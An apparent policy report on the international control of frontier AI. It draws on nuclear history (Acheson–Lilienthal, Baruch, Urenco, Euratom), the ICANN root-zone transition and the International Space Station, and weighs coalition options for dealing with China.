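Britain had the first organised bomb programme, but it paused the work during the war and sent its experts to the Manhattan Project. On 19 August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill set the terms in the Quebec Agreement. Neither country would use the bomb against the other. Each would need the other's consent to use it against anyone else or to give information to a third party. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the joint work. Churchill accepted whatever terms the American president considered fair for commercial uses after the war.

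Britain therefore had a veto over American use of the bomb, but only because Roosevelt had promised it in secret. Congress never voted on the agreement, and hardly any of its members knew about it. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed to continue full collaboration after the defeat of Japan. Truman became president seven months later without knowing about this promise of cooperation, and Zaidi and Dafoe say he ignored it once he found out.

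Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, wanted a much wider agreement. He met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin negotiations on international control. His memorandum to Roosevelt called for a complete exchange of information and some guarantee of common security, but it didn't explain how countries would check on each other or what would happen to existing plants. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. Bohr believed he had made a good impression on Roosevelt, but Roosevelt mainly saw him as a possible security risk.

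So few people knew about the bomb that hardly anyone in government could plan for its control. Serious planning began only after Hiroshima, when Stalin was already committing to build his own.

### How the Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have worked

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to study the control of atomic energy, partly to keep the subject away from Congress. The committee recruited five consultants. David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency, chaired the group, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer did most of the drafting. They finished the report in under eight weeks.

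*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) rejected the popular idea of inspection as the main safeguard. Making fuel for power stations and making material for bombs involve mostly the same steps, so inspectors would have to work out what a plant's owner intended. One type of enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors who understood the process as well as its operators did. Barnard and colleagues doubted that able people would take such a dreary job, and expected that foreigners constantly questioning a country's good faith would cause political trouble.

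Their solution was to change what counted as a violation. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium. It alone could mine and refine them, enrich uranium, make plutonium or do research on atomic explosives. If inspectors found a government running a uranium mine, they wouldn't need to ask what the uranium was for, because running the mine would itself be a violation.

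Countries and companies could do the safer work under licence, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine, running small research reactors and, some years later, generating power. The Authority would lease them the fuel and keep ownership of it, which would give its staff a right to visit. It would also "denature" the fuel by mixing in another form of the same element, to make it hard to use in a bomb. The consultants thought a country that diverted the fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons from it. But the licensed reactors would depend on fuel from the Authority's own plants, which would also generate power, so about half of all atomic power would remain an international monopoly.

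The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries to keep what the consultants called a strategic balance. No country could gain a large advantage by seizing the plants on its own soil, and the others would take any seizure as a warning that the country might be preparing for war. The Authority would also do research, even on explosives, so that its staff would recognise a new route to the bomb. If the staff suspected a site they had no right to enter, they might take their evidence to the International Court, which could ask the country to let them in.

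The United States would hand over its knowledge and its plants gradually. Acheson's committee sketched the order in its covering letter:

| Point in the process | What the United States would disclose | What the Authority would control |
|---|---|---|
| Talks at the United Nations | Enough for others to judge the plan | Nothing yet |
| The Authority begins work | Most of the remaining science | Raw materials |
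| It is ready to run industrial plants | Technical know-how | Production |
| It is ready to study explosives | How to build a bomb | Explosives |

The committee estimated that the first disclosure might save an industrial country up to a year of a five-year bomb programme. The United States could keep making bombs after the Authority was established, and the plan set no date for stopping. But the final section of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* accepts that the plan would eliminate nearly all of the American advantage once it was fully in operation.

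Denaturing was the weakest part of the plan. The State Department published the report on 28 March, and by 9 April it was responding to doubts about denaturing in a press release, reproduced in the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, had called in some of the project's leading scientists to judge how much safety denaturing offered. The report's consultants had admitted that a country could reverse the process with enough effort. Zaidi and Dafoe call it a speculative technical fix that history has not borne out. Without denaturing, the Authority would have found it much harder to separate the power stations it could license from the plants it had to own.

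### Baruch's terms and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan at the United Nations. Baruch didn't want to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants, and he changed their plan substantially. In his version of 14 June 1946, violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. Private companies would do the mining and refining. The Soviet Union would have to submit to a survey of its raw materials before the United States gave up anything comparable.

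Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed almost the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. The United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone had checked whether the Soviet Union was building one.

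Baruch made the veto his central issue, though it probably mattered little. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, pointed out that if one country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond however they liked, including by war. Wallace had a better objection to the order of the steps. The Soviet Union's only bargaining leverage was American ignorance of its uranium and its scientific progress, and Baruch wanted it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because Washington could have withdrawn at that point, having gained valuable intelligence and lost almost nothing.

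In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended the plan. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

### The law that cut off Britain

While the diplomats argued, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The Act put a civilian commission in charge of the Manhattan Project's plants and made the government the sole owner of the material for bombs. It also classified nearly all information about atomic weapons and the production of that material, whoever had discovered it. Americans could not exchange information with other countries, even on industrial uses, until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

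The Act made no exception for Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. The Act's sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, reportedly told Churchill years later that there would have been no such Act if Congress had seen the Quebec Agreement. British ministers decided in January 1947 to build their own bomb. A year later, Britain gave up its veto over American use of the weapon in return for limited technical cooperation. Britain got even this partly because it had a claim to half the uranium from the Belgian Congo, which the Americans needed. Close cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had shown that it could make a hydrogen bomb.

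How the United States treated Britain is better evidence about nationalization than the talks with Moscow, because many of the other obstacles were absent. The two countries were allies that had worked on the bomb together, and their leaders had agreed to continue, but the United States still stopped sharing. This strongly supports the view that a national project makes sharing harder.

But secrecy law caused the damage here, and a government can impose secrecy on a company it doesn't own. The American directive of June 2026 cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models while Anthropic remained private. Military ownership doesn't explain the break with Britain very well either, since the civilian commission was under the same prohibition.

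### Why the talks with Moscow failed

Stalin's determination to have a bomb is probably the most important reason. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, historians believe that he was fully committed to getting one after August 1945 and unlikely to accept any form of international control. He opposed foreign inspections and hoped the talks would embarrass the United States and reveal something about its programme. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. He added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons", so this explanation also depends partly on what Stalin expected of the Americans.

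Baruch's terms made an agreement less likely, but they probably weren't decisive. The consultants' original plan would also have let the United States keep its bombs while other countries opened up their territory. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown it where to bomb the Soviet programme. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was overdetermined, and that clearer and better-informed policymaking probably wouldn't have prevented it. They think an agreement would have required something like Stalin's death in 1945, a Soviet Union content with junior status, or rough military parity. They also caution that historians know much less about the Soviet side. The Soviet Union never had to respond to the consultants' version, so nobody can be sure how it would have responded.

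State ownership probably did less harm than either of these, but the secrecy that came with it made American decisions worse. Groves usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the government's senior scientific advisers, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up in about four. Secrecy rules kept them from arguing the point properly. Groves's estimate relied partly on his belief that the United States and its allies could monopolise high-grade uranium, and he kept the effort to do so secret too. Officials who expected a long monopoly had little reason to give it up for a treaty. Even the military was badly informed. One war plan from January 1946 required 196 atomic bombs, but the United States had about seven at the end of that year.

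The atomic case is also evidence against the idea that a nationalized technology has one accountable owner. The State Department, the army, Congress and Baruch's team competed to set policy, and Bush complained in November 1945 that he had never taken part in anything "so completely unorganized". Byrnes left powerful senators out of his early diplomacy, and they undermined it. Nationalizing a lab would remove its shareholders from such a negotiation, but many other people could still block a deal.

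Still, state ownership had some of the advantages its supporters claim. The consultants could offer the Authority the main American plants without worrying about shareholders. Private interests may even have narrowed the offer. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Baruch gave mining back to companies to protect the industry's autonomy. People inside the state project also produced the most ambitious proposal for giving it up. Groves signed the committee's letter recommending the plan for consideration, although two months earlier he had told Congress that the United States should keep its atomic weapons unless the world had a realistic and enforceable agreement to outlaw them.

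Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that radical plans can become official policy during a crisis but lose support within months, so they recommend a coalition broad enough to include hard-headed nationalists. They want technical experts to help draft proposals and to learn enough politics to defend them, and they want governments to hear from a wide range of people before making more information secret. They add that officials close to retirement may be unusually willing to take risks for international control. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, made his strongest appeal for it just before he left office. Public opinion helped less than it might have. In September 1945 about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought the United States couldn't keep it for long.

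### When a company was the vehicle

In the satellite case, the United States shared control of Intelsat through a private company, COMSAT, whose shareholders did not stop Washington from giving up its majority. This counts against the claim that a government has to own an industry before it can share control of it.

Private ownership may not have made the difference, because the two cases also differed in other ways. Intelsat's founding partners were allies, and Washington kept the rockets, which were the dangerous part. The consultants of 1946 could not separate the dangerous part of atomic technology so easily, which is why they placed so much hope in denaturing. Congress also required cooperation with other countries in the 1962 satellite law, whereas the 1946 atomic law prohibited it until Congress was satisfied with the safeguards. In both cases the government broadly followed the law,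 regardless of who owned the equipment.

### What survives the case against nuclear analogies

All of this assumes that atomic energy can teach us something about AI. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She thinks analysts have paid too little attention to three parts of the comparison: command and control, safety, and the idea of AI as a new Manhattan Project.

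She compares the American president, who alone can order a nuclear strike, with the heads of AI companies. Both make enormous decisions as individuals, but a nuclear strike kills people directly, while a released model does harm later, when other people misuse it. She quotes two experts who say that nothing with nuclear weapons is equivalent to publicly releasing a general capability that anyone can use and improve. She still finds the analogy useful as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility, and she wants the US government to have more time to deal with the risks. Her warning applies to a national project too, since nationalization could replace a chief executive's decision with a president's.

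Other differences make the 1946 plan hard to copy. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) considers AI and the bomb more different than alike, and recommends norms of responsible behaviour over attempts to lock AI down. It does identify one useful similarity in that both require limited physical inputs. But uranium had few commercial uses in 1946, so an authority could plausibly own all of it. Advanced chips do ordinary work in data centres worldwide, so possessing them can't in itself be a violation.

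An unauthorised training run above a set size could count as a violation in itself. Both MacAskill's plan and MAGIC depend on such a rule, and it keeps the best idea in the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, because inspectors wouldn't have to guess what the model was for. The protection against seizure carries over less well. A country that seized a uranium plant would still have had to make its bombs, which would have given others time to react, whereas one that seized a data centre might be able to run the model the same day.

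Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, whereas nobody has found a point at which more capable AI stops being worth having. If they are right, a leader in AI would have even less reason to share than the United States had in 1946. The evidence about secret promises, rival agencies and bad estimates applies to AI better than the technical comparison does, because a government could make the same mistakes with almost any powerful technology.

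### What matters more than ownership

Nationalizing first probably makes international control somewhat harder, unless the government commits to sharing at the same time. Nationalizing helps a government deliver what it has promised. But the United States had plenty to share from its atomic project and still shut out its closest partner.

The timing of an offer of international control matters more than who owns the labs. An offer has a better chance before rivals have committed to their own projects, which is roughly what Bohr argued in 1944. Nobody knows whether Stalin would have accepted an offer then, but by 1946 he was very unlikely to. A government planning to nationalize its labs could announce its terms for sharing beforehand, to give other countries an alternative to a rival programme.

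Partners also have more leverage if they hold something the leader needs. In 1948, the United States listened to Britain because of its uranium, when Roosevelt's promise was no longer enough. Britain's own weapons programme helped to restore the partnership ten years later. For now, the countries in the chip supply chain have similar leverage over an American AI project.

The legislature has to know about any promise to partner countries and agree to it. When Congress broke the promise to Britain, most of its members didn't know the promise existed. A nationalization law could name the partner countries, let their cleared staff see secret work, and state what the government must hand over and when. Congress could still repeal such a law, but it would have to do so openly.

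## What Urenco, Euratom and the internet address system show

Governments have sometimes been more generous with a strategic technology than the United States was with Britain after 1946. In 1957 six European states gave Euratom legal ownership of their enriched uranium and plutonium. In 1970 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to share the gas centrifuge, which can make material for bombs, and in 2016 the United States stopped supervising the internet's address system. In each case the governments gave up less than it might seem, which probably helps explain why the arrangements have lasted.

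### Urenco's three equal partners

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 6%, and bombs usually need about 90%. Gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed, can enrich uranium to either level.

By the late 1960s the three countries had each made progress with centrifuges, while the United States dominated enrichment in the West. Public Citizen, an American advocacy group, describes their joint company, Urenco, as a key part of Europe's effort to break that monopoly. The governments drew up a declaration of principles in November 1968 and agreed on a company in March 1969, according to WISE International, an anti-nuclear group. The plan that December, according to Hansard (1969), the record of the British Parliament, was for an enterprise based in Britain to own and run the plants and another based in Germany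 to design and build them. Capenhurst in England and Almelo in the Netherlands would share the first 350 tonnes a year of enrichment capacity.

The three countries signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970, and it took effect in July 1971. The treaty, published by the UK government as *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), gives each country, or a company it nominates, the right to an equal interest. A Joint Committee with one representative from each government supervises the companies and can issue binding directives. Its decisions, which must all be unanimous, cover secrecy, safeguards, the sites of major plants, any change in who takes part, and whether information or equipment may leave the three countries.

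Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that requiring unanimity could make such a committee weak. The treaty avoids much of this problem by making refusal the default for exports. Urenco can't send a centrifuge abroad until all three governments approve, so any of them can stop an export by doing nothing. The committee has less power to make the company change course, because one government that sides with the company can block the other two.

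The treaty also bars its members from exploiting centrifuges commercially outside the partnership. A government planning new commercial research must first offer the work to the joint companies and give them four months to accept. Members can leave after ten years, with a year's notice, but the rules on secrecy, safeguards and weapons continue to apply until the parties agree on replacements.

Urenco succeeded as a business. *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013) puts its capacity at the end of 2012 at 16.9 million units, about 48 times the initial plan, and its share of the world market at nearly 30%. But none of the founders was far ahead of the others, so their agreement is weak evidence of whether a leader would share.

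### Using a centrifuge without knowing how to build one

The arrangement with France is a better comparison, because by then Urenco had centrifuge technology, which France had never had. The French company Areva needed to replace an old enrichment plant, and centrifuges would use about one-fiftieth of the energy, according to Pintat (2005), *coopération dans le domaine de la technologie de la centrifugation*, a report to the French Senate. The Almelo treaty barred Urenco from transferring the technology unless the governments made a separate agreement.

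Urenco and Areva solved this by splitting the business in two. The Enrichment Technology Company (ETC) would develop and build centrifuges, and Areva would buy half of it from Urenco. When the European Commission (2004) reviewed the merger, it recorded that ETC would be limited to research, design and manufacture. Areva and Urenco would both buy centrifuges from ETC and continue to compete for enrichment customers.

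An operator can feed uranium gas into centrifuges and take enriched gas out without knowing how to make a rotor that survives the speeds involved. Hibbs and Rengifo call the plants "black boxes", at least in principle, because the companies that run them have no access to the technology inside. Restricting access matters more because agents for Pakistan stole Urenco's designs in the 1970s.

The Treaty of Cardiff turned this separation into law. The treaty, reproduced in the UK government's *Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007), puts ETC under a committee of four governments that must decide unanimously. The governments must also ensure that owning shares does not by itself give shareholders access to classified information, so Areva could own half of ETC without any right to see its secret drawings.

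The separation has never been complete. Pintat says Areva got an operating licence, not a technology transfer, but adds that ETC would provide the know-how to design, build and run the plant. This know-how falls well short of knowing how to make a centrifuge, though it would still help a country that wanted its own enrichment programme. Hibbs and Rengifo also found "gray" areas, where nuclear regulators and the people assembling the machines received limited design information.

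France would have taken a serious risk by relying on sealed machines if its supplier could stop delivering them. The Cardiff treaty protects Areva's right to as many centrifuges as it certifies it needs, and prohibits ETC from discriminating between customers in the four countries. In return, France had to put the plant under international inspection and promise not to make weapons-grade uranium for bombs. Anthropic's foreign customers had no comparable protection when the US government cut them off in June 2026.

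Centrifuges came to the United States on similar terms. According to Urenco's *Annual Report 2022*, a 1992 treaty allowed classified information about a planned American plant to enter the country on the conditions agreed at Almelo. The UK government's *Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations using Gas Centrifuge Technology* (2012) contains a 2011 treaty that covers any further plants. Classified information normally goes first to the American nuclear regulator, and the technology can go from the United States only to the other countries in the agreement.

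The American arrangement gives governments a weaker way to settle disagreements. The Almelo treaty provides for arbitration unless a government objects on security grounds, while the 1992 treaty provides only for consultation. When a dispute arose over how to interpret the 1992 treaty, the Congressional Research Service (2014) found no existing legal authority that would compel the US Energy Department to change its position.

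### The British submarine request

Urenco's rules on military use have a large gap. The joint companies may not make weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons, but the treaty doesn't mention submarine reactors, and British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium. On 29 June 2026 Urenco announced that Britain had asked it to help re-establish a supply of reactor fuel for defence. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026), the treaties don't prohibit this. Britain could build a separate plant, because the ban on acting outside the partnership covers only commercial work.

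Article IV of the Almelo treaty might still be an obstacle. It bars a government from using information it received under the treaty outside the collaboration, unless the parties agree otherwise. The Dutch foreign minister told parliament that when Urenco began, Britain reserved the right to use the company's technology for national defence, and that Urenco must cooperate. The International Panel on Fissile Materials says it is unclear whether anyone documented this reservation.

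German member of parliament Mareike Hermeier argues in taz's *Deutscher Urananreicherer* that the unanimity rule gives Berlin a veto. That is doubtful, since the Joint Committee's power over transfers applies to exports from the three countries, and Capenhurst is in one of them. Germany, the Netherlands or France would probably have a better chance of blocking the supply of centrifuges through ETC's board.

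The German government may soon have more influence over Urenco. The utilities E.ON and RWE hold the German third of the company. Käckenhoff and Hansen (2026), in *Medien*, relayed press reports on 13 November that Berlin wanted a third of Urenco, after a 4 billion euro item for energy shareholdings appeared in the budget. The government declined to comment, but dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Berichte* reported that parliamentary circles had confirmed the plan. Realtid's *Tysklands energiplan* cites German government sources as saying that American buyers had shown interest and that Britain wanted the company to stay in European hands. If those sources are right, the governments care a good deal about who owns the shares, even though shareholders can't see the designs.

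### Euratom

The treaty that created Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, went much further on paper. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed it in March 1957. Article 86 makes the Community the owner of "special fissile materials", which include plutonium and enriched uranium. But Article 87 gives anyone who has lawfully acquired such material an unlimited right to use and consume it. A utility can therefore burn fuel that belongs to the Community without giving up much control over its reactor.

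Military material is largely exempt from the Community's ownership, which covers only material under its safeguards. Article 84 excludes from those safeguards material that a state is processing for defence or storing at a military site under its operational plans. France could therefore develop nuclear weapons as a member, even though the Community officially owned its civilian plutonium.

The treaty also created a Supply Agency with the first option on nuclear materials produced in the member states and the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts. The treaty's drafters expected a uranium shortage, which never came. From 1960, the Agency's rules allowed buyers of natural uranium to find their own suppliers and negotiate the terms, so despite its exclusive right, the Agency often did little more than approve contracts.

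France also made some deals without the Agency. It argued that the supply rules had lapsed, because the treaty required governments to confirm or replace them after seven years and they had done neither. The European Court of Justice ruled against France in December 1971, holding that the old rules applied until new ones replaced them. The members never agreed on a full replacement, so the Agency's monopoly survived in law, but companies mostly did their own buying.

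Joint reactor development went worse. Euratom's researchers worked on ORGEL, a reactor that used heavy water and an organic coolant, but no utility ordered one. France preferred its own gas-cooled design, while utilities elsewhere increasingly bought American reactors, some with American loans. Each government also wanted the work for its own companies. When Euratom's second five-year research programme ended in 1967, the members couldn't agree on a third and financed the work year by year.

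Euratom's safeguards lasted because most members found them useful. The United States accepted Euratom's inspections as meeting its condition for supplying fuel, so members avoided separate American inspections. West Germany and Italy preferred inspectors from a body in which they had a say, and France could keep its weapons programme hidden. After the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the members without nuclear weapons kept the system through a 1973 agreement under which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks Euratom's findings.

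The inspectors also have real powers. Companies must keep records of their nuclear material and give inspectors access to places, data and people. If a company breaks the rules, the European Commission can withdraw its material or put the company under outside management for up to four months. The Commission imposed outside management in 1990, after a German fuel factory sent enriched uranium to the United States by mistake. These powers work on companies but would be much less useful against a government that had decided to cheat.

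### The internet's address system

Computers on the internet find each other by numeric address, and the domain name system translates names into those addresses. A small file called the root zone lists the servers responsible for endings such as .com and .de. Until 2016, the Californian nonprofit ICANN managed changes to this file and allocated large blocks of addresses under a contract with the US Commerce Department. ICANN checked each requested change to the root zone, the department's telecommunications agency (NTIA) confirmed that ICANN had followed its procedures, and the American company Verisign published the new file.

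On 14 March 2014, NTIA announced that it wanted to give up this role and asked ICANN to organise the design of a replacement. The plan needed broad support and had to keep companies, engineers and civil society involved. It also had to preserve the system's security and stability, meet its users' needs and keep the internet open. NTIA refused to accept any plan that gave its role to a government-led or intergovernmental body. The United States was releasing control without internationalising it, partly to keep other governments from taking over.

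Congress tried to slow the transfer. Budget laws passed in December 2014 and December 2015 barred NTIA from spending money to give up its role, and the second ban ran until 30 September 2016. In June 2015 the House voted 378 to 25 for a bill that would have given Congress thirty legislative days to review the plan, but it never became law. In September 2016 Senator Ted Cruz led a last, unsuccessful attempt to extend the spending ban, warning that authoritarian governments would gain power to censor the internet.

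Arizona, Nevada, Oklahoma and Texas sued on 28 September, arguing, among other things, that the government was giving away federal property without Congress's approval. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had already concluded that the root zone was unlikely to be federal property. On 30 September a federal judge in Texas refused to stop the transfer, and the contract expired that night.

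The United States could give up its role in the internet address system because the role gave it no decisive advantage, whereas a state with the most capable AI would be giving up far more. The role did bring some influence; in 2005, for example, the Commerce Department asked ICANN to delay a decision on .xxx, a domain for pornography. But deleting a rival's domain from the root zone would probably have destroyed that influence, because network operators follow the root zone file voluntarily and could have switched to another. After Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013, the role was also a diplomatic burden.

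### What carries over to weights, compute and release authority

| | Urenco | Euratom | Internet addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held control before | Three governments with their own centrifuge programmes | Six governments and their companies | The US Commerce Department, through its contract with ICANN |
| What moved | Commercial development and enrichment, under a joint committee | Legal ownership of civilian fissile material, supply rights and inspection | Supervision of the root zone and address allocation |
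| What governments kept back | Secret designs from French and American plant operators; Britain's military option | Military material, reactor choices and, in practice, much of the buying | .gov and .mil; American jurisdiction over ICANN |
| How long it took | About 32 months from declaration to treaty in force | About 31 months from the Messina conference of 1955 to treaty in force | About 31 months from announcement to completion |
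| What held it together | Equal shares, vetoes on exports and a profitable business | Useful inspections and exemptions for weapons | Voluntary cooperation and a shared need for one address system |

France's entry into the centrifuge business also took about 31 months, from the companies' agreement in November 2003 to the Cardiff treaty's entry into force. Different starting dates would change these figures, but each transfer took far longer than the lead Amodei thinks American labs have over Chinese ones. Governments that began negotiating only after a breakthrough might therefore finish far too late.

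The most useful feature for model weights is the separation of use from knowledge. A partner could use a model through a remote connection, or on sealed hardware in its own country, without being able to copy the weights or learn how the lab trained it. Labs already sell remote access, so Cardiff would mainly add a guaranteed right to supply. That right would have to cover new models too, since a centrifuge can run for decades but an old model soon loses much of its value.

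The seal would also be harder to maintain for AI, because a customer can use a model's answers to train another model, while enriched uranium reveals little about how to build a centrifuge. An AI treaty that copied Almelo's focus on commercial use would leave each member free to start a military project with what it had learned. The British request suggests that governments should settle the question of military use before they share anything.

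Compute is more like the nuclear material Euratom oversees, because inspectors can count chips and check companies' declarations about them. Legal ownership by an international body would add little if members kept an unlimited right of use. A central buying agency would have more to do than Euratom's did because advanced chips are scarce, but scarcity would also give members more reason to bypass it.

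The way the United States gave up control of the root zone is worth copying in part for release authority. NTIA published its conditions before anyone wrote the transition plan, and ICANN and Verisign ran the new process alongside the old one for ninety days before the transfer. An international body could take over a check like NTIA's, on whether a lab had completed the required safety tests. A leader would probably give up that check much more readily than the decision whether to release a model that had passed the tests.

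## Bringing rivals into a coalition

Allies founded Urenco, Euratom and Intelsat. A coalition controlling frontier AI would have to decide what to do about China, whose labs Amodei estimates are only six to twelve months behind American ones. The coalition could admit China as a founding member, admit it later if it accepted certain rules, or exclude it until the coalition had a secure lead.

The kind of coalition China would be joining also matters. A joint project gives its members some access to models, methods or chips. An agreement to hold back only requires its members to stop doing certain things, and each can keep most of its secrets. Rivals could sign such an agreement at the start without trusting each other with much of value.

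### Keeping rivals out

Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal only when the race was clearly won. Amodei similarly proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) an "entente" of democracies that would secure the chip supply chain, keep chips from adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. The democracies would also offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for support, until even their worst adversaries were better off accepting the offer than competing.

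This approach makes sense mainly because nobody can take back knowledge once they have shared it. If China joined a joint project, learned the methods and left after two years, its own programme would be faster than if it had never joined. A rival with votes could also block decisions, which is partly why the Americans kept the Soviet Union out of the Intelsat negotiations. And a coalition that has shared its methods may no longer have a lead that gives it time to work on safety.

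But exclusion works only if those left behind accept it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that they probably wouldn't. A state would see a rival's attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to its survival, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it succeeded, and everyone might suffer if it lost control of its AI. The paper expects the threatened state to try to stop the project. It might begin with spying and covert sabotage of training runs, then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to missiles. The paper calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already roughly describes the position of the leading AI powers.

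Some simple arithmetic shows what this means for a coalition without China. Let $p$ be the chance that the coalition's project would give it dominance, $L$ what China would lose in that case, $q$ the chance that sabotage would prevent it, and $C$ the cost of sabotage, including retaliation. Sabotage is worthwhile for China if

$$q\,p\,L > C$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $L = 100$, $C = 40$ and $q = 0.6$. When the project has a 50% chance of success, sabotage is worth 30, which is less than $C$, so China holds back. When the chance reaches 80%, sabotage is worth 48, which is more than $C$, so China attacks. The coalition could halve $q$ by protecting its data centres better, which would reduce the value of sabotage to 24. But if China saw the defences being built, it would have a reason to attack before they were finished. A credible offer to share the benefits could instead halve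 $L$, which would also reduce the value of sabotage to 24 but wouldn't give China a reason to attack early.

If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, a coalition can exclude China and stay ahead of it but can't safely rush to build superintelligence. MacAskill's plan to put half the data centres outside the United States would also give a saboteur more countries to threaten, some of them much less able to retaliate.

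The threat may be weaker than this suggests. China would need to know how close the project was, and a lab can make decisive progress in software without building anything a satellite can see. Bombing an American data centre would also mean attacking a nuclear power. Covert tampering is more believable, but it might delay the project by only a few months. Still, a coalition might find a promise to China worthwhile even if it thought an attack was unlikely.

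### Chips in return for rules

In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe proposes a coalition open to countries that accept its rules. Members would regulate their own frontier AI for safety and share its benefits widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also use measures such as withholding chips and cloud computing to stop outsiders from undercutting these commitments. The United States and its allies could enforce this because they dominate the supply chain for advanced chips.

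This gives a rival something to gain by cooperating, and lets the coalition judge the rival by its actions instead of guessing at its intentions. It would also give the allies a reason to write rules that an outsider could meet.

Much depends on whether China still wants the chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips they can buy with a licence, and were trying to build their own supply, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thinks they are probably many years behind. The low orders may only show that China doesn't want second-tier chips, but if it caught up, the offer would lose most of its appeal.

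Chips also keep working after a buyer breaks its promises. Rented computing power would be a better reward, because the data centre's owner can cut off access.

### An agreement before anyone builds superintelligence

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty that would include China from the start. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, monitor those above $10^{22}$, and supervise any cluster with more computing power than about 16 Nvidia H100 chips. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer. People could still use today's AI. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could act to stop it.

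Scher and colleagues think superintelligence could kill everyone, whoever builds it. In that case an American lead protects nobody, so the United States has no reason to wait for one before talking to China. Waiting could also make a deal harder, as it did with atomic weapons.

The draft avoids handing know-how to a rival, since the two countries wouldn't build anything together. But it needs very good verification, and more efficient methods could let researchers get dangerous results from smaller training runs. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist. A government that thinks superintelligence is controllable would see the treaty mostly as a demand to give up its lead, which is probably why governments have to agree on the danger before they discuss terms.

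### How Russia joined the space station

The International Space Station is the best-known case of a coalition letting in a former enemy. In January 1984 President Reagan announced that the United States would build a station within a decade and invited its allies to take part. Canada, Japan and nine European countries signed an agreement with the United States in September 1988. The agreement gave the United States the lead in management and had the partners supply laboratories and a robotic arm.

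By 1993 NASA had spent billions of dollars on a space station and launched none of it, and in June the House of Representatives came within one vote of cancelling the project. Russia had the world's most experienced station crews but very little money. American officials also worried that unemployed Russian rocket engineers would work for Iran or another hostile government.

To join the space station partnership, Russia had to agree in July 1993 to stop transferring rocket engine technology to India and to follow the rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that restricts missile exports. In September the American vice-president and the Russian prime minister agreed on a joint station, and in December the existing partners formally invited Russia. The United States had already settled most of the enlargement with Russia by the time the allies approved it.

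NASA paid Russia about $400 million over four years, partly for American visits to Russia's Mir station. NASA also paid for Zarya, the first module of the International Space Station, which was built by Russia and owned by the United States. Russia supplied the Zvezda module, which contained the living quarters and the engines that keep the station in orbit. It also supplied Soyuz capsules to carry crews and serve as lifeboats. Zvezda arrived in July 2000, about two years late, because the Russian government hadn't paid for the work on time.

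The first partners gave up a lot to include Russia. The station moved to an orbit that Russian rockets could reach, which cut the cargo the space shuttle could carry there by roughly a third. Canada, Europe and Japan became less important because Russia ran its own part of the station and kept that part entirely for its own use. The partners also had to renegotiate their agreement. Fifteen governments signed the new one in January 1998, and it took effect in March 2001, more than seven years after the invitation.

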